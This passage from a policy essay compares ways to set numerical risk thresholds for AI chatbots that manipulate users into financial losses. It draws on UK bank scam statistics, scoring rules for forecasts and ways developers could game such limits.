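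A steep line could also be crossed by a model however few people it harmed. The FTC's data on older fraud victims implied a tail index of about 1.5 for losses above $100,000, so the number of victims falls more slowly as losses grow than a line with a slope of −2. Any model with losses like these would cross the line at some loss size. The regulator would have to end the line somewhere, perhaps at the most a person could realistically lose.

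### Breadth or depth

A two-part test might fail a model if it harms more than 10,000 people per million conversations, or if more than five people lose over $100,000. Raman and colleagues support the general idea, since they want thresholds to cover both small harms that add up and single catastrophes. The EU Code of Practice similarly refers to large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

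The table applies every design to the three models.

| Limit per million conversations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of $1.75 million | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Three severity bands | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Line with a slope of −1 (K = 1.75 million) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Line with a slope of −2 (K = 10 billion) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Breadth or depth | Fail | Pass | Fail |

B passes the two-part test despite having the highest expected loss, because it harms a moderate number of people by a moderate amount. Adding a limit on expected loss would prevent this, and the test would then use all three measures. With the limits in the table, all three models would fail, so a regulator wanting to allow some of them would have to loosen at least one limit.

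### How the UK compares its banks

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) already reports scams by both number and value. PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. It ranks the 14 largest banking groups, from worst to best, on scam payments their customers sent before 7 October 2024.

| Bank | Rank by number | Rank by value |
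|---|---|---|
| Starling | 1st | 9th |
| Monzo | Joint 2nd | 5th |
| Metro Bank | Joint 2nd | 1st |
| TSB | 7th | 2nd |
| AIB | 14th | 14th |

Starling's customers sent 131 scam payments per million, compared with 91 per million at TSB. But TSB's customers lost £278 to scams for every £1 million they sent, while Starling's lost just under £170. An official who saw only one of these measures would send investigators to Starling if it was the first and to TSB if it was the second.

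The average scam payment at TSB was about three times the size of the bank's average payment, compared with about 1.3 times at Starling. Starling's scam payments were not necessarily smaller in pounds, because the two banks' ordinary payments may differ in size.

The type of scam probably explains part of the difference between the measures. Purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, made up 73% of cases but 27% of the money lost. Investment scams made up 4% of cases and 25% of the money lost, so the average investment scam cost about 17 times as much as the average purchase scam.

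Among firms that received scam payments, the rankings differ even more. Nearly 11% of the payments received by Guavapay, a small payment company, were fraudulent. That made it the worst by number, but it isn't among the 20 worst by value. GC Partners was second worst by value and isn't among the 20 worst by number.

Since October 2024, the PSR has required banks to reimburse most victims, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. It doesn't combine the two rankings or set a limit on either. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the money the policy covered, or £173 million. Because banks' payments now depend on the amount lost and not the number of cases, they have more reason to prevent one large investment scam than a dozen small purchase scams. AI developers generally don't have to reimburse victims, so a threshold would have to provide more of the incentive to prevent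 harm.

### One enormous loss

Suppose one more person talks to model B and loses $5 million. The number of victims rises from 1,000 to 1,001, but the total loss jumps from $2 million to $7 million. The 99th percentile of victims' losses stays at $2,000, while the average loss among the worst-hit 1% rises from $2,000 to about $500,000. The top severity band goes from zero victims to one, which is still within its limit of five. The same loss would exceed the limit set by either of the sloping lines.

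*Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures* (Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo, 2010) found that value at risk, estimated directly from past losses, is robust to small changes in the data, while expected shortfall is not. It also found a conflict between robustness and subadditivity, the rule that the measured risk of two things combined should never exceed the sum of their separate measured risks. A regulator therefore has to decide whether it worries more about one odd data point or about companies splitting up their products to lower their measured risk.

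Robustness to outliers is only desirable if the outliers are mistakes, and a $5 million loss may be real. Counting victims in bands by size of loss is a reasonable compromise, because the count includes the $5 million loss but isn't dominated by it.

### Checking forecasts after release

A threshold that relies on a developer's forecasts needs a way to score them afterwards. A good scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a chance q that somebody will lose over $100,000 in the first month, but reports a chance f. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 if there is such a loss and 0 if not), and lower scores are better, the expected score is

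q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

The expected score is lowest when f = q. A developer that believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 if it reports 20%, and about 0.18 if it reports 5%.

The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that such rules exist for averages and percentiles but not for expected shortfall on its own. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that expected shortfall can have one if the forecaster also reports value at risk. The usual rule for averages is squared error, which works badly for heavy-tailed losses because one huge loss can outweigh years of good forecasts. Forecasts of how many victims will fall in each band are much easier to score.

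Someone still has to find the victims. If few report their losses, a developer that forecast too little harm will appear to have been right.

### Lowering the count without the losses

A developer under pressure to meet a limit will usually start with the harms that are easiest to prevent. Suppose a chatbot manipulates 1,000 people into losing $100 each and ten people into losing $50,000 each. A new filter catches 900 of the small cases because they follow a crude, familiar script, but it catches none of the large ones. The number of victims falls by 89%, from 1,010 to 110. The total loss falls by only 15%, from $600,000 to $510,000, and the ten people still lose $50,000 each.

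Google's manipulation threshold refers to expected harm, but under its framework, safeguards are adequate when they have reduced the increase in the "likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. The filter would do well under a literal reading of that standard.

The other designs have weaknesses too. If the limit is on expected loss, a company can choose a low estimate of the mean loss, which outsiders will find hard to check. With severity bands, a company could stop its chatbot from discussing payments over $100,000, and some victims would lose $99,000 instead. A company could also lower any rate per conversation by attracting more low-risk users. A yearly limit on the number of victims would prevent that, but it would be harder for popular products to meet.

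Companies can also dispute what counts. Sending and receiving banks disagreed over whether some claims were scams, and the PSR let the firms that received the most scam payments submit evidence to have the data changed. Disputes over what counts as manipulation would probably be worse.

Splitting a risk into smaller parts is another way to stay under a limit. Koessler and colleagues say that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, and cite American rocket launches as an example. Regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for all of a company's chatbots.

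Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate different steps, so no one person can steer the result. For manipulation, one team could estimate the attempt rate, another the success rate and a third the losses. This would work best if at least one team didn't work for the developer.

### One number or several

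A single number provides a clear trigger for action and makes models easy to compare. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. If thresholds for different dangers use the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, a company can also see whether it is spending too much on reducing one danger and too little on another.

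However, the UK bank rankings show how much information a single number can leave out. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also criticise companies for treating thresholds as strict lines between safe and risky models. They would prefer probabilities that developers update as evidence arrives. They also object to vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Vagueness seems the more serious problem for manipulation, because nobody can show that a company has broken a limit that isn't clearly defined.

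A regulator could set a limit on each of the three measures in advance and require action if a model exceeds any of them. This would provide a clear trigger without reducing the measures to a single number. Without limits, a company that reports several measures can draw attention to whichever looks best. However, three limits would cause more false alarms than one, because each uncertain estimate could exceed its limit by chance.

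### From test scores to losses

The most serious objection to all of these designs is that estimating losses from a capability test requires assumptions about who will use the model, what attackers will try and how well defences will work.

Phishing shows how much expected harm depends on these assumptions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and co-authors in which people clicked on 54% of automated phishing messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without false alarms. If nobody filters their email, 1,000 automated messages would get 540 clicks. If everybody uses a filter that good, they would get about 15. The expected harm differs by a factor of 36, even though the model's capability is the same in both cases. Attackers would presumably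 look for ways around the filter, however.

The best reply is that capability thresholds depend on the same assumptions about users, attackers and defences, but don't state them. A company that restricts a model at a 50% success rate but not at 40% has in effect used those assumptions to decide that the harm at 40% is tolerable. Writing them down lets other people challenge them.

Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. For phishing, its parts would include how convincing the messages are, who the attackers are, how often defences detect the messages and how quickly defenders adapt. The developer updates the whole network when any of these changes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too little data to fill it in, and that such networks often simplify each step to success or failure. A network that recorded only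 success or failure would treat losses of $50 and $50,000 alike, so one for manipulation would also need a distribution of losses.

Nobody yet has enough evidence to base decisions on such estimates alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applied its method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a numerical limit. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that risk thresholds measure risk directly but are hard to apply reliably, while capability thresholds are easier to measure but less direct. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says it is still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Fraud is a more promising place to start than biological weapons, because it happens every day and banks record the losses. Election manipulation is not a more promising place to start,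 because nobody has agreed on a unit of loss.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise, in which companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the latter. For the chatbot with 1,000 attempts per million conversations and a mean loss of $2,000, a limit of $500,000 implies

maximum added success rate = $500,000 / (1,000 × $2,000) = 25 percentage points

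The developer could then run an ordinary experiment to check whether the model raises the share of people who pay by more than 25 percentage points. If bank records later showed a mean loss of $20,000, the limit would fall to 2.5 points. A model that had passed with a five-point increase would then need new safeguards, even though it had not changed.
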